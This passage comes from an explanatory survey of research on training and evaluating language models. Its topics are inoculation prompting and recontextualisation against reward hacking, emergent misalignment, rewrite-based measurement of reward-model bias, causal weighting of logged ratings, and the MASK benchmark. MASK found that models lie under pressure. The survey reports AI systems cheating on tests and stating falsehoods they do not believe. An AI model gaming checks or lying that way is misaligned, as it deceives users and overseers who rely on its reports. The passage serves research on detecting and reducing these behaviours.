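Another reader suspected that filtering had removed the problems where a model would naturally hack, leaving those where it could talk about hacking but had little reason to do it. The researchers replied that, with ten attempts per problem, they could often find an honest solution even where hacking was common. That reduces the selection effect but doesn't eliminate it, because the filter still removes any problem where all ten attempts are hacks.

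The most useful missing control is to train on the code without the reasoning. If hacking no longer rose, the reasoning would be the main cause. Several readers suggested this test, and the researchers agreed it would be valuable but had not run it. Rewriting the reasoning to leave out the tests would also help check this. The researchers had confirmed the effect in only one kind of programming task, so it may not occur with responses that contain no reasoning or with other kinds of misbehaviour.

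For the oil question, the comparable mistake would be to sample responses under the instruction "agree with the user", keep only those that choose A, and treat them as free of sycophancy. Many might still spend a paragraph looking for reasons to choose B. A developer using such responses should inspect their whole text and compare the result of training on them with the result of training on the same text under its original prompt.

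### Inoculation prompting and the distance between prompts

Inoculation prompting, which appeared at about the same time as recontextualisation, pairs a permissive training prompt with a fixed set of responses, many of which may contain the misbehaviour. In an example from Anthropic, the training data include code that cheats on tests, and the developer adds an instruction encouraging such cheating to every training prompt. The developer drops the instruction after training.

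*Inoculation Prompting* (2025) proposes that the instruction narrows the gap between how the model already behaves and the behaviour shown in the training data, so training changes its general behaviour less. In the paper's simple demonstration, all the training responses are in Spanish and in capital letters. If every training prompt includes "You always speak in Spanish", the model learns to write in capitals but still answers in English when the instruction is removed.

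*Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* (Riché and Warncke, 2026) offers another explanation for part of the effect. A model trained with the same sentence in every prompt may learn to behave in the new way mainly when that sentence is present. Any fixed sentence can have this effect, even one unrelated to the unwanted behaviour. If the developer removes the sentence before testing, the unwanted behaviour will appear less often, and wanted behaviour can weaken too.

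One study repeated and extended seven earlier experiments, adding irrelevant sentences such as "Venus is the only planet that spins clockwise" as controls. Several of the experiments concerned emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow fault, such as writing insecure code, begins to misbehave in unrelated conversations. In the insecure-code experiment, one irrelevant prompt significantly reduced emergent misalignment, as did training with one standard system prompt and testing with another.

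Riché and Warncke also replaced the single inoculation prompt with thousands of rewordings, so the model couldn't rely on one fixed sentence. This usually restored some of the wanted behaviour that the fixed prompt had suppressed, but in most cases more of the unwanted behaviour returned too. However, in the Spanish experiment, irrelevant prompts made both traits carry over more strongly to ordinary conversations, and the programming experiment was inconclusive. Each data point comes from a single training run.

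They think that when inoculation works well, most of its effect comes from the meaning of the prompt, but they could not determine the share in each experiment. They recommend using irrelevant prompts as a baseline, varying the wording of fixed prompts, and testing all models with a system prompt that none of them saw in training. This last step keeps the change between training and testing similar for the treated and untreated models.

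*Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* provides evidence that a prompt's meaning matters. In experiments on three models with 6.9 billion parameters each, prompts that called for the unwanted trait reduced emergent misalignment more than placebo prompts did. Strong inoculation prompts cut it from around 7% to 0.2–0.3%.

The same confound can affect recontextualisation, because its permissive training prompt is also missing in ordinary use. A researcher who had worked on the method commented that irrelevant prompts had also reduced misbehaviour in a couple of those experiments, and had affected the wanted behaviour less. A researcher from the conditionalisation study suggested in reply that the wanted behaviour was more robust because the training data showed it directly, whereas the misbehaviour was only a side effect.

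Tests with permissive prompts offer some evidence that recontextualisation does more than make misbehaviour conditional on permission. If that were all it did, giving permission should have brought the misbehaviour back. Models trained this way still misbehaved most when the test prompt encouraged it, but that was also where they improved most over ordinary training. This argument doesn't apply to inoculation on fixed data, where the model does learn to misbehave when the instruction is present.

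### Keeping the wanted behaviour

In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the wanted behaviour from the unwanted more directly. They assumed the developer could identify clean examples, 5% of the data, that showed only the wanted behaviour. They paired these with varied prompts that did not request the unwanted behaviour, and repeated the clean examples until they made up 25% of training. The other examples kept the inoculation prompt.

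Across six combinations of model and behaviour, this made the unwanted behaviour appear less often without a request, and on average it preserved more of the wanted behaviour than ordinary inoculation. To test whether the improvement came from repeating clean examples, the researchers also repeated them just as often with the inoculation prompt attached. That helped, but less than giving them varied prompts.

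The unwanted behaviour appeared much more often under ordinary prompts when the researchers let flawed examples into the clean set, but putting clean examples among the inoculated ones made little difference. If a developer is unsure about an example, it is therefore safer to leave it out of the clean set.

The model still produces the unwanted behaviour when users request it, and sometimes when they don't. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* reports that the behaviour is more likely to return when a prompt produces internal activations similar to those from the inoculation prompt, and that similar wording only partly predicts its return. A developer who tests only prompts worded like the inoculation prompt may therefore miss some of the prompts that bring the behaviour back.

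Researchers also disagree about how specific the permissive instruction has to be. Mallen, in *Alex Mallen's Shortform*, notes that inoculation on fixed data worked best with quite specific descriptions of the misbehaviour, so the developer has to predict it. General instructions worked well in on-policy reinforcement learning at Anthropic. Mallen expects recontextualisation to resemble training on fixed data in this respect, but when its developers tested it on GPT-4.1-mini, a general instruction to overfit to the criteria did better than instructions describing each exploit.

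Suppressing a bad answer also doesn't supply a good one. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* describes a test in which users make false claims about greatest common divisors. The model has to reject the claim and give the correct number, and inoculation rarely led it to do both. For the oil question, such training might stop a model from endorsing B, but if no prompt gets the model to explain why A is right, the developer still needs another source for the reference.

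## How do edited responses and logged outcomes supply missing comparisons?

The methods so far changed the prompt and collected the new response. A developer can also keep the prompt and ask how a different response would have scored. Suppose a reward model gives a high score to a long argument for A on the oil question, and the developer suspects that the score depends more on length than on ecology. Scoring a shorter version of the same argument would help test this. The dataset probably has no such version, but a language model can write one for the reward model to score.

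Logs of real use are harder to work with because the outcome is a click or rating from a person who saw only one response. The developer has to use other people's reactions to other texts to estimate how that person would have reacted to a different response.

### Rewriting a response twice

In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025) measure how much a reward model's score depends on one attribute of a response, such as its length or sentiment. The naive method takes the difference between the average scores of responses with and without the attribute. If the negative film reviews in a dataset contain more typos than the positive ones, the difference will include the effect of the typos.

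One improvement is to have a language model rewrite each response, changing only the attribute, and compare the two scores. But GPT-4o, the OpenAI model that did the rewriting, also corrected typos without being asked. The difference in scores between a messy original and its tidier rewrite therefore mixes the effect of the attribute with the effect of tidying.

Reber and colleagues therefore rewrite the rewrite, restoring the original attribute, and compare the two rewritten texts. Let $a_i$ be 1 if response $y_i$ has the attribute and 0 if it doesn't, and let $\mathrm{Re}(y, a)$ be the rewrite of $y$ that sets the attribute to $a$. The estimated effect for one response is

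$$\hat\tau_i = \begin{cases} r\big(x_i, \mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y_i, 0), 1)\big) - r\big(x_i, \mathrm{Re}(y_i, 0)\big) & \text{if } a_i = 1 \\[4pt] r\big(x_i, \mathrm{Re}(y_i, 1)\big) - r\big(x_i, \mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y_i, 1), 0)\big) & \text{if } a_i = 0 \end{cases}$$

Averaging over all responses estimates the attribute's average effect. Averaging only over responses that originally had the attribute estimates the effect for that group, which may differ from the effect for the rest.

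Suppose a reward model gives a correct answer to the oil question 5 points, adds 1 point for a confident tone and subtracts 2 for typos. The dataset contains a confident response with typos and a hedged response without them. The rewriter changes the tone as instructed but also always fixes typos.

| Original | Score | Score of rewrite | Score of second rewrite | Effect from one rewrite | Effect from two |
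|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident, typos | 4 | 5 | 6 | 4 − 5 = −1 | 6 − 5 = 1 |
| Hedged, no typos | 5 | 6 | 5 | 6 − 5 = 1 | 6 − 5 = 1 |

The naive method gives 4 − 5 = −1, so confidence appears to lower the score by one point. The average effect is 0 with one rewrite and 1, the correct value, with two. Single rewrites give the wrong answer here because typos are more common in one group. If both originals had contained typos, the errors would have had opposite signs and cancelled out.

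### When the errors cancel

Reber and colleagues prove that the double rewrite gives an unbiased estimate under two assumptions. The first is that the accidental changes follow the same distribution in both directions, so the rewriter is no more likely to fix typos when adding confidence than when removing it. The second is that the accidental changes add to the score separately from the attribute:

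$$r = u(x, a, z) + v(x, e)$$

Here $z$ stands for features that rewriting doesn't change, such as the topic, and $e$ for those it may change, such as spelling. Both rewritten texts have the same expected value of $v$, so subtracting one score from the other leaves only the change in $u$.

The invented example shows what happens when either assumption fails. If the rewriter also adds a supporting detail worth half a point whenever it makes a response confident, the estimate rises to 1.5. If confidence earns its point only in text without typos, the true average effect for the two originals is 0.5, because one of them has typos. The double rewrite still gives an estimate of 1, because it compares only versions without typos.

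The assumptions also require the second rewrite to have the same expected side effects as the first. A rewriter that makes the text more polished with each rewrite would violate this requirement.

One of the paper's examples shows a change that depends on the direction of the rewrite. When GPT-4o had to make a positive answer about a criminal justice degree negative, it changed "able" to "unable" in describing what the degree can provide. The score fell from 0.107 to 0.039, then returned to 0.109 after the second rewrite. The first rewrite probably made the answer less accurate as well as less cheerful, and a second rewrite cannot separate the two effects. In other cases, the attribute barely applies to the text. When GPT-4o had to restore a negative tone to a neutral question about folding clothes, it produced the phrase "frustratingly square".

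### Tests of the double rewrite

To check the method against a known answer, Reber and colleagues added typos only to film reviews that began with a vowel. Typos should lower a reward model's score, and the first letter should not affect it. In one review, the first rewrite removed the opening "It" and fixed the typos, which raised the score from −7.6 to −5.6. The second rewrite restored the "It", and the score stayed at −5.6. As the researchers added more typos, the naive and single-rewrite methods estimated a growing penalty for the vowel, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero.

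In another test, the researchers replaced the reward model with a sentiment classifier, whose output length should hardly affect. They selected reviews so that length and positive sentiment became increasingly correlated. The naive estimate changed a great deal, the single-rewrite estimate drifted slightly below zero, and the double-rewrite estimate stayed stable. These tests are partly simulated because the researchers created the correlations, though the reviews are real.

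Nobody knows the true effects for reward models in use. On several leading models, the naive method gave much larger effects than the double rewrite for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller ones for sentiment. Reber and colleagues suggest that much of the "length bias" reported by others may come from the naive method. NCSOFT built one of the models to correct another model's biases, including a preference for length. By the double-rewrite estimate, it had improved less than it appeared to and may have started to penalise complexity.

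The method is cheap, costing about \$60 to rewrite 25,000 film reviews twice. Its results cover only the reward model, so they don't show how a language model trained on that model's scores would behave.

### Training on edited pairs

Edits can also supply training data for a reward model. Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens*, edited responses in two ways to separate length from content. Some edits changed a response's length but kept its meaning, for example by adding filler or removing repetition. Others kept the length but changed the content, such as by removing details or substituting information.

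GPT-4o-mini produced about 945,000 edited pairs from 50,000 preference pairs in which the preferred response was the longer one. A classifier then checked whether the edits had kept or changed the meaning as intended. It rejected only about 1% of them, so either the edits were good or the check was lenient.

Next, the researchers discarded the original preference labels and used OpenLLaMA-3B, a small open model, to score each pair. They classified a pair as length-biased if more than half of the edits to length reversed the model's preference. By this test, 23,651 of 49,861 pairs (47.43%) were biased. That figure applies only to pairs selected because the longer response had won. Some reversals would occur without length bias, because adding filler or paraphrasing changes more than length.

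Suppose the model ranks a long response $A$ above a shorter response $B$, but ranks $B$ higher once an edit has cut $A$ to $B$'s length. Kim and colleagues add the shortened $A$ and $B$ to the training set, with $B$ marked as better. They also pair $A$ with a version of it that has the same length but worse content, marking $A$ as better. This produced 412,286 training pairs.

Shortening $A$ supplies the missing response but not a reliable judgement of it. The label in favour of $B$ assumes that, at equal lengths, the model's preference reflects the quality of the content. But the original annotators preferred $A$, and if they did so because of its content, the shortened $A$ should still win and the new label is wrong.

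Kim and colleagues fine-tuned an existing reward model on these pairs and compared the result with the original model and with ODIN, an earlier method for reducing length bias. In the table, RewardBench is a general test of reward models. The last column covers pairs from a public chatbot comparison site in which people preferred the much shorter response.

| Reward model | RewardBench, chat questions | RewardBench, average | Agrees with people who preferred the shorter response |
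|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 71.8% | 48.6% | 24.9% |
| ODIN | 49.9% | 49.6% | 46.3% |
| Trained on edited pairs | 49.1% | 50.6% | 49.3% |

In all three tests, the model chooses between two responses, so guessing would score 50%. The original model usually chose the longer response even when people had preferred the shorter one. Training removed that tendency, but the model's scores are now about 50%, and it lost its advantage on chat questions. The results show that the model stopped favouring length, but not that it learned to recognise better content.

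The language models trained with these reward models provide better evidence for the method. Kim and colleagues compared the trained models' responses with those of Llama-2-7B-chat, an older Meta model, and adjusted the results for length. The win rate was 19.0% with the original reward model, 12.2% with ODIN and 37.2% with the reward model trained on edited pairs. Training with the edited-pair reward model also made responses roughly half as long as training with the original. ODIN's responses were slightly shorter than that but won much less often, so brevity alone doesn't explain the improvement. It remains unclear how a reward model with near-chance accuracy produced it.

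### Making preference pairs by prompting

*Aligning Large Language Models with Counterfactual DPO* (Butcher, 2024) describes four versions of a method that creates preference pairs without editing or annotation. The same model answers a request under different instructions, and the developer assumes that the better instruction produces the better response. The developer then trains the model on the pair with direct preference optimisation.

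| Version | Preferred response comes from | Rejected response comes from | Prompt used in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encourage | Request plus a good instruction | Request alone | Request alone |
| Discourage | Request alone | Request plus a bad instruction | Request alone |
| Contrastive | Request plus a good instruction | Request plus a bad instruction | Request alone |
| Negate | Request alone | Request plus a bad instruction | Request plus the bad instruction |

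The last version has the same structure as the preference pairs that Irpan and colleagues built from clean and wrapped prompts. The model learns to respond as if the unwanted instruction were absent.

Butcher tested the method on Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model, with 1,000 examples per experiment. In the first experiment, Butcher trained the model to leave names of people and places out of news summaries. Before training, the model mentioned 4.37 names per summary on average, or 1.25 when the prompt asked it to censor them. After training with the "encourage" version, it mentioned 0.20 without the instruction.

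When a user asked the trained model to include full names, the average rose to 1.78. Another round of training with the "negate" version lowered it to 0.32 for the same request. This may help protect privacy, but the model will also ignore users who have a good reason to ask for names.

The method did less well with the vaguer goal of avoiding social bias. Before training, the model scored 61.7% on BBQ, a test for biased answers where higher scores are better. The "discourage" version raised this to 66.9% and the contrastive version to 66.7%. The "encourage" version lowered it to 59.4% and cut accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, from 81.8% to 61.4%. It can be easier to prompt a model to show an obvious fault than a good quality, and Butcher suggests that the model had trouble following an abstract instruction to be unbiased. If so, the supposedly better responses may have been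 no better than the ordinary ones, and nobody had checked them.

In a third experiment, Butcher tried to stop the model from adding information that wasn't in the supplied text. The contrastive version raised the share of factually consistent responses from 92.4% to 96.0%, the largest gain of the four kinds of training tested, which included ordinary fine-tuning.

Reber and colleagues point out that because the model writes the two responses in each of Butcher's pairs separately, they may differ in unintended ways. A kind answer and an ordinary answer about the oil spill might also give different facts. This does no harm if the developer only wants more responses like the kind one, but it makes the pairs unreliable for measuring the effect of kindness.

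### Weighting logged outcomes

A log contains texts and people's reactions to them, such as upvotes or star ratings. Lin, Ben-Michael and Morency (2024), in *Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem*, train language models on such logs, without a second response to each prompt. They warn that readers choose what they read. For example, people who use hate speech are more likely both to read hateful posts and to rate them highly, so a model trained on those ratings may learn that hateful posts are good.

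Lin and colleagues therefore rely on datasets in which a crowdsourcing platform assigned texts to readers at random. They want to know the average rating a model's texts would receive if random readers saw them. For each text $y_i$ in the log, let $s_i$ be its rating, $q(y_i)$ the probability with which the platform assigned it, and $\pi_\theta(y_i)$ the probability that the model would write it. The estimate is

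$$\hat V = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\pi_\theta(y_i)}{q(y_i)}\, s_i$$

The fraction gives more weight to texts that the model would produce more often than the platform showed them. Causal preference optimisation adjusts the model to raise this estimate.

In an invented example, a platform shows text A to 80% of readers, who rate it 3, and text B to the other 20%, who rate it 6. A new model would write A 20% of the time and B 80%, so its true average rating would be 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 6 = 5.4. In a log of ten readers, eight see A and two see B. Each rating of A gets a weight of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, and each rating of B gets a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4. The weighted average is (8 × 0.25 × 3 + 2 × 4 × 6)/10, which is also 5.4.

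The large weights make the estimate unstable. If three readers happened to see B instead of two, the estimate would jump to about 7.7. Lin and colleagues reduce this problem by adding a second model, $\hat g$, that predicts a text's rating:

$$\hat V_{\mathrm{DR}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\pi_\theta(y_i)}{q(y_i)}\big(s_i - \hat g(y_i)\big) + E_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\hat g(y)\big]$$

The last term is the predicted average rating of the new model's texts. The sum corrects that prediction using the errors on logged texts. Suppose $\hat g$ correctly predicts 3 for A but predicts 5 instead of 6 for B. The predicted average is 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 5 = 4.6. If two of the ten readers saw B, the correction is 2 × 4 × 1/10 = 0.8, which gives the true average of 5.4. If three saw B, the estimate is 5.8, which is much closer to 5.4 than the earlier estimate of 7.7.

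Statisticians call this estimator doubly robust because it is unbiased if either the assignment probabilities or the predictions are correct. In a randomised dataset the probabilities are known, so bad predictions cannot bias the estimate. A developer can therefore train $\hat g$ on ordinary logs, which are plentiful, even if those logs are confounded. The predictions must still be somewhat accurate to make the estimate more stable. Lin and colleagues report that both methods outperformed their baselines, and that the doubly robust version still performed well under difficult confounding.

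Weighting also requires overlap, which means the model can write only texts that the platform could have shown. Taken literally, this requirement is almost never met for free text. A platform that assigns 10,000 fixed posts gives every other post a probability of zero, while a language model can write endless new ones. Lin and colleagues think this is unlikely to cause trouble in practice, because developers often first fine-tune the model on the same kind of text. But even if the new posts are similar in style, they have no ratings, so the developer has to assume that readers would react to them as they did to comparable old ones.

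### Removing a known confounder

Most companies have more ordinary logs than randomised data. In *Aligning Language Models with Observational Data*, Loghmani (2025) shows how training on such logs can go wrong. On Academia Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site, answers posted on Mondays get higher scores than those posted on Fridays. Question scores and views follow the same pattern, which suggests that the cause is traffic more than quality.

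Loghmani added "Happy Monday!" to the start of every Monday answer, kept the real votes, and trained a model to prefer higher-scoring answers. The word "Happy" appeared in 1.1% of the untrained model's answers to new questions. Fine-tuning on the answers raised this to 13.7%, close to the one in seven days that are Mondays. Preference training raised it to 21.2%. The model had learned to use the greeting more often than it appeared in the training answers, although the greeting made no answer better.

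Ordinary logs still contain useful information. Loghmani used real experiments in which the news site Upworthy showed different readers different headlines for the same story. Loghmani trained one model on the comparisons and another on a simulated log that kept only one headline from each experiment, with its click rate. On new pairs of headlines, the first model scored 0.82 at identifying the better one and the second scored 0.74, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The log contained about 26% as many headlines, so the difference also reflects the amount of data.

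Loghmani's correction, called DeconfoundLM, treats the outcome as a sum:

$$s_i = g(y_i, F_i) + h(C_i) + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $g$ is the effect of the text and other relevant features $F_i$, $h$ is the effect of recorded confounders $C_i$, and $\varepsilon_i$ is noise. The method estimates $h$, subtracts it from each outcome and trains on the remainder. For rental listings, $C$ might be the price. Titles containing "affordable" may do well because cheap homes attract more bookings, and a model trained without the correction might use the word for a luxury villa.

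Estimating $h$ is difficult when the confounder and the quality of the text vary together. Loghmani used an instrumental variable, which affects the outcome only by shifting the confounder, and estimated the confounder's effect from the resulting changes in the outcome.

A simulation using real sports articles tested this correction. A headline's "performance" was its positive sentiment plus 0.1 times the popularity of its topic, plus noise. In the simple case, popularity depended on the region of the team in the headline, with East Coast teams the most popular. In the harder case, popularity also fell by 10.5 points for each point of sentiment. The net effect of sentiment on performance was then 1 − 1.05 = −0.05, so positive headlines appeared to do slightly worse.

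| Training signal | Mean sentiment, simple case | Mean sentiment, harder case | Headlines naming East Coast teams, harder case |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.450 | 0.450 | 696 |
| True sentiment plus noise | 0.881 | 0.881 | 466 |
| Observed performance | 0.727 | 0.493 | 1,119 |
| Observed performance, with popularity as an extra input | 0.822 | 0.521 | 808 |
| DeconfoundLM | 0.842 | 0.850 | 490 |

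The counts are out of 3,000 headlines. In the harder case, giving the reward model the popularity figure hardly helped, but subtracting popularity's estimated effect achieved most of the possible gain.

The simulation was built to suit the method, with a recorded confounder whose effect was simply additive. It also depends on a causal story that can't be confirmed from the data. In Loghmani's account, sad events both draw larger audiences and lead to sad headlines. If the sad headlines themselves drew the audience, a cheerful headline would lose readers, and the uncorrected model would be right to avoid it. The real data left the same uncertainty, because monthly changes in Upworthy's click rates might come from traffic or from changes in its editorial staff. If better editors caused the changes, subtracting the effect of the month would be a mistake.

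### Who wrote the prompt

The user can also be a confounder. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) apply the potential-outcomes framework to preference data in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*. The treatment is a prompt with two responses, and the outcome is which response the person prefers. The observed preferences show what people would prefer for any prompt and pair of responses if consistency, exchangeability (which they call unconfoundedness) and overlap (positivity) hold.

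Unconfoundedness often fails when users write their own prompts, because the same trait can affect both what they ask and which answers they prefer. In Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's example, medical experts ask more specialised questions and also prefer more technical answers. Suppose, for illustration, that 80% of experts and 20% of other users prefer the technical answer, and that experts write 90% of specialised questions but only 10% of everyday ones. The technical answer will then win 74% of comparisons on specialised questions and 26% on everyday ones. A reward model that sees only the texts will learn to favour technical answers to specialised questions. A patient who asks a specialised question will then get the technical answer, although 80% of non-experts would prefer the plain one.

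Recording each user's expertise would let the developer compare experts with experts and patients with patients. This works only if some patients in the data asked specialised questions. Assigning prompts at random removes the confounding, but experts and patients will still disagree, so a single average preference may suit neither group.

Positivity cannot hold for whole texts, such as Lin and colleagues' posts, because no dataset contains every possible response. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar replace it with two weaker assumptions. The first is that a limited set of features, such as topic, tone and correctness, captures everything about a text that affects people's preferences. The second is that every combination of those features can appear in the data. A developer can then predict how people will react to a new response from their reactions to earlier responses with the same features.

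Even these assumptions are hard to meet. Professional questions rarely get informal answers, and complete answers are rarely short. If the logs contain no short, complete answers, weighting cannot show how people would react to them. The effect of one feature may also depend on another, since people want more concise writing in a summary than in a story.

An editor, human or machine, can shorten a complete answer to the oil question without removing any step of the argument, and the developer can then ask people to rate the edited answer. This adds a short, complete answer, a combination missing from the logs, provided that the edit changes nothing else.

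## How do prompt pairs evaluate behaviour that has no answer key?

An evaluator who does not know the right answer can still compare two of a model's answers. If a model tells one user that an oil spill lowered soil nutrients and tells another that the same spill raised them, the evaluator can see that at least one answer is wrong without knowing any ecology.

The scoring method depends on how the change to the prompt should affect the answer. If it should have no effect, the evaluator measures agreement between the two answers. The biased reasoning rate counts only changes towards the option that the cue favours. When a pair calls for two different texts, such as essays for and against a policy, a grader compares their quality. In tests of explanations, someone predicts how an edit to the prompt will affect the model's behaviour, and the evaluator runs the edited prompt to check the prediction.

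### Honesty under pressure

A model lies if it asserts something it believes to be false, so testing its honesty requires finding out what it believes. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) did this by prompting a model about the same fact in two ways. Each of their 1,500 examples concerns a checkable proposition, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. A human-written pressure prompt creates a situation in which a false statement would be useful, for example in a press release. Neutral prompts ask about the same fact without that pressure.

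The researchers ask the model the neutral question three times. For yes-or-no propositions, they add two related questions that a model with a settled view should answer consistently with the first. If the answers conflict, they record that the model has no belief on the matter, so it cannot count as lying. "Belief" here means only an answer that stays the same across neutral prompts. Another language model extracts the value asserted in each response, and a program compares the values. A phrase like "some people say" counts as asserting nothing.

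Let $B$ be the model's belief, $S$ its statement under pressure and $T$ the truth. The model lies when $S \neq B$, and its belief is accurate when $B = T$. The honesty score does not depend on $T$, so the method could in principle work on questions nobody can answer.

Suppose a model is writing for an oil company's press office, and the spill in fact lowered soil nutrients. There are four possible results.

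| Neutral answer | Statement under pressure | Honesty | Belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nutrients fell | Nutrients fell | Honest | Accurate |
| Nutrients fell | Nutrients rose | Lie | Accurate |
| Nutrients rose | Nutrients rose | Honest | Inaccurate |
| Nutrients rose | Nutrients fell | Lie | Inaccurate |

In the third row, the two answers agree, but both are wrong. In the last row, the model's statement is true but counts as a lie because it contradicts the answer it gave without pressure.

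The following results are for models from 2024 and early 2025.

| Model | Honest | Lie | Evasive or no belief | Accurate belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 47.6% | 26.6% | 25.8% | 82.2% |
| GPT-4o | 21.8% | 44.5% | 33.7% | 78.6% |
| Grok 2 | 14.2% | 63.0% | 22.8% | 72.5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.9% | 13.1% | 73.0% | 23.0% |

The benchmark's headline honesty score is the share of examples on which the model did not lie. By that score the tiny Llama model (86.9%) beats Claude 3.7 Sonnet (73.4%), mostly because Llama often either had no stable belief to contradict or avoided committing itself. Among examples where a model either lied or was honest, Claude was honest on 64%, Llama on 51% and GPT-4o on 33%.

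The same problem affects a finding about scale. Across 27 models, those trained with more computation tended to have more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but lower honesty scores (−0.60). The correlation with honesty weakened when Ren and colleagues left out the examples on which a model had no belief, and vanished when they also ran each pressure prompt ten times and counted a model as lying if it lied even once. The results support the claim that larger models were no more honest, but it is much less clear that they were less honest.

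Newer models do better. On Scale Labs' *MASK* leaderboard, which uses 500 private examples, Claude Sonnet 4 scores 95.3% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 82.1%, both with extended reasoning switched on. A score of 95% means that the model lied on about 5% of examples. The other 95% can include evasive responses and responses from models without a clear belief, which together make up between 25% and 35% of responses, according to Scale Labs.

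Ren and colleagues checked the automatic scoring against 150 examples labelled by hand, and it agreed with the human labels 86.4% of the time. As a second check, they removed the pressure and asked GPT-4o whether its earlier statement had been true. Its replies matched the scoring in 83.6% of cases, excluding evasive responses. The scoring is good enough to separate Claude 3.7 Sonnet from Grok 2, but I would not trust it to rank models a few points apart.

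The comparison works only if the pressure prompt gives the model a motive to lie but no new evidence about the answer, because a model that changes its answer in light of evidence isn't lying. Ren and colleagues therefore excluded prompts that mentioned new findings. In 27% of the private examples, the system prompt gives the model the relevant fact and encourages it to tell the user something else. These examples have no neutral prompt, so the model's answer is compared with the supplied fact.

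The lie rates also don't estimate how often models lie in ordinary use, because the contributors wrote their prompts to elicit lies from seven particular models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini. About half of the prompts about disinformation explicitly ask for the false position. A model that complies might deceive the eventual readers, but not the user who asked. MASK counts this as lying, though some would call it assisting a lie.

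MASK doesn't measure lies of omission, and it can miss false confidence. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports a surprising number of cases in which the model confidently stated an answer it was unsure about. If an unsure model gives varying answers to the neutral prompts, MASK records no belief, so it can't count anything the model then asserts under pressure as a lie.

### Political even-handedness

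To test a model on a political question, an evaluator might ask for an essay in favour of a higher minimum wage and then for one against it. Good essays will contain different arguments, and neither is the correct answer, but each can serve as the standard for the other. If the model writes three pages of argument for one side and a paragraph full of disclaimers for the other, the evaluator can tell that it treated them unequally without knowing what the minimum wage should be.

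Anthropic scored several models for even-handedness in 2025. Fortune (2025) reported 97% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for xAI's Grok 4, 94% for Anthropic's own Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 66% for Meta's Llama 4. Fortune described the top three as roughly level.

Anthropic had also trained Claude for this kind of behaviour and rewritten its system prompt, the instructions that precede a conversation. According to Fortune, the new instructions tell Claude to use neutral terms, to avoid volunteering political opinions, and to be able to pass an "Ideological Turing Test". Passing means describing a view so well that its supporters would think the speaker was one of them. This standard is more demanding than equal treatment because it compares each response with what informed supporters would say.

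A model can treat both prompts in a pair equally and still respond badly, by refusing both or by writing two weak essays. Reporting refusals separately helps identify the first case, and Fortune notes that Claude's refusal rate was low. Comparing the two essays can also miss a slant they share. If both treat the minimum wage purely as a question about employment, someone who cares mainly about poverty among working people will find neither fair.

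The two prompts in a pair sometimes call for different answers. Suppose one user asks a model to explain why vaccines cause autism, and another asks it to explain why they don't. Two equally confident explanations would get full marks for balance, but one would be false. The model should apply the same standard of evidence to both claims, which here means rejecting the first and accepting the second.

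Requests for advocacy are less clear-cut, because a user may want the best case for a position they know is weak. If the best essay anyone could honestly write deserves 9 out of 10 for one side and 6 for the other, a model that writes essays worth 8 and 5 falls one point short on each. That seems fair, but a grader who compares the essays directly will see a three-point gap. The model could close that gap by writing a worse essay for the stronger side or by inventing evidence for the weaker one. Scoring the shortfalls instead would avoid this, but the grader would need to know how good each essay could have been, which is close to needing an answer key.

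An evaluator can make the evidence equal by inventing a budget plan, attributing it to one party and then to the other, and asking the model to assess it each time. The figures are identical, so they can't explain a difference in the assessments. Researchers who test for bias against social groups swap names and demographic details for the same reason. But we can learn little from invented budgets about how the model treats the real disputes that people ask about.

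A perfect score does not show that a model is accurate, because a model that gave supporters of both parties the same wrong polling date would still be even-handed. Anthropic tests election integrity separately, and on a new set of longer conversations Claude Opus 5 produced fewer failed and borderline responses than its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.8. The company describes the two models as comparable on bias and integrity overall, which is reassuring only to the extent that Opus 4.8 was already even-handed.

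### Do the stated reasons predict the change?

No answer key records why a model gave an answer, but an explanation usually implies a testable prediction. If a model chose B because the user suggested it, its answer should change when the suggestion is removed. Researchers call an explanation counterfactually simulatable if it helps an observer predict the model's behaviour on altered inputs. In a prompt pair, the model's response to the edited prompt serves as the answer key for that prediction.

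Most such tests plant a known cue in the prompt. *Would this change your answer?* (August 2026) studies odd behaviour in ordinary use, where nobody knows the cause in advance. The researchers sampled 30 responses to each of several thousand prompts, mostly from real chatbot conversations. Claude Opus 4.6 picked out unexpected behaviour, then ran 10 to 15 experiments on each case, editing the prompt and sampling again. In one case, Gemma 3 27B was asked to explain code containing a function called randomNum(max, min), and it misstated the function's range in 26 of 30 responses. When Claude renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30. The original names had caused the error, because the function doesn't treat "max" as a maximum.

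The researchers turned these experiments into claims that a given edit would change how often the behaviour occurred by at least 30 percentage points. They labelled a claim true if the edit had changed the rate by at least 50 points, labelled it false if the change was 15 points or less, and dropped the cases in between. They also removed edits that changed several things at once, edits whose effect did not reproduce, and behaviour with only a vague cause. These filters make the labels dependable but also remove many of the cases that would be hardest to explain.

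They first used the claims to test three tools that try to describe a model's internal activations in readable form. Claude Opus 4.8 judged how likely each claim was to be true, with or without a tool. Given only the conversation, it rated a random true claim above a random false one 81.4% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. With the tools, it did so 80.8% to 81.2% of the time. The tools often identified both the edited feature and the behaviour, but rarely the link between them.

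### Training a model to predict its own answers

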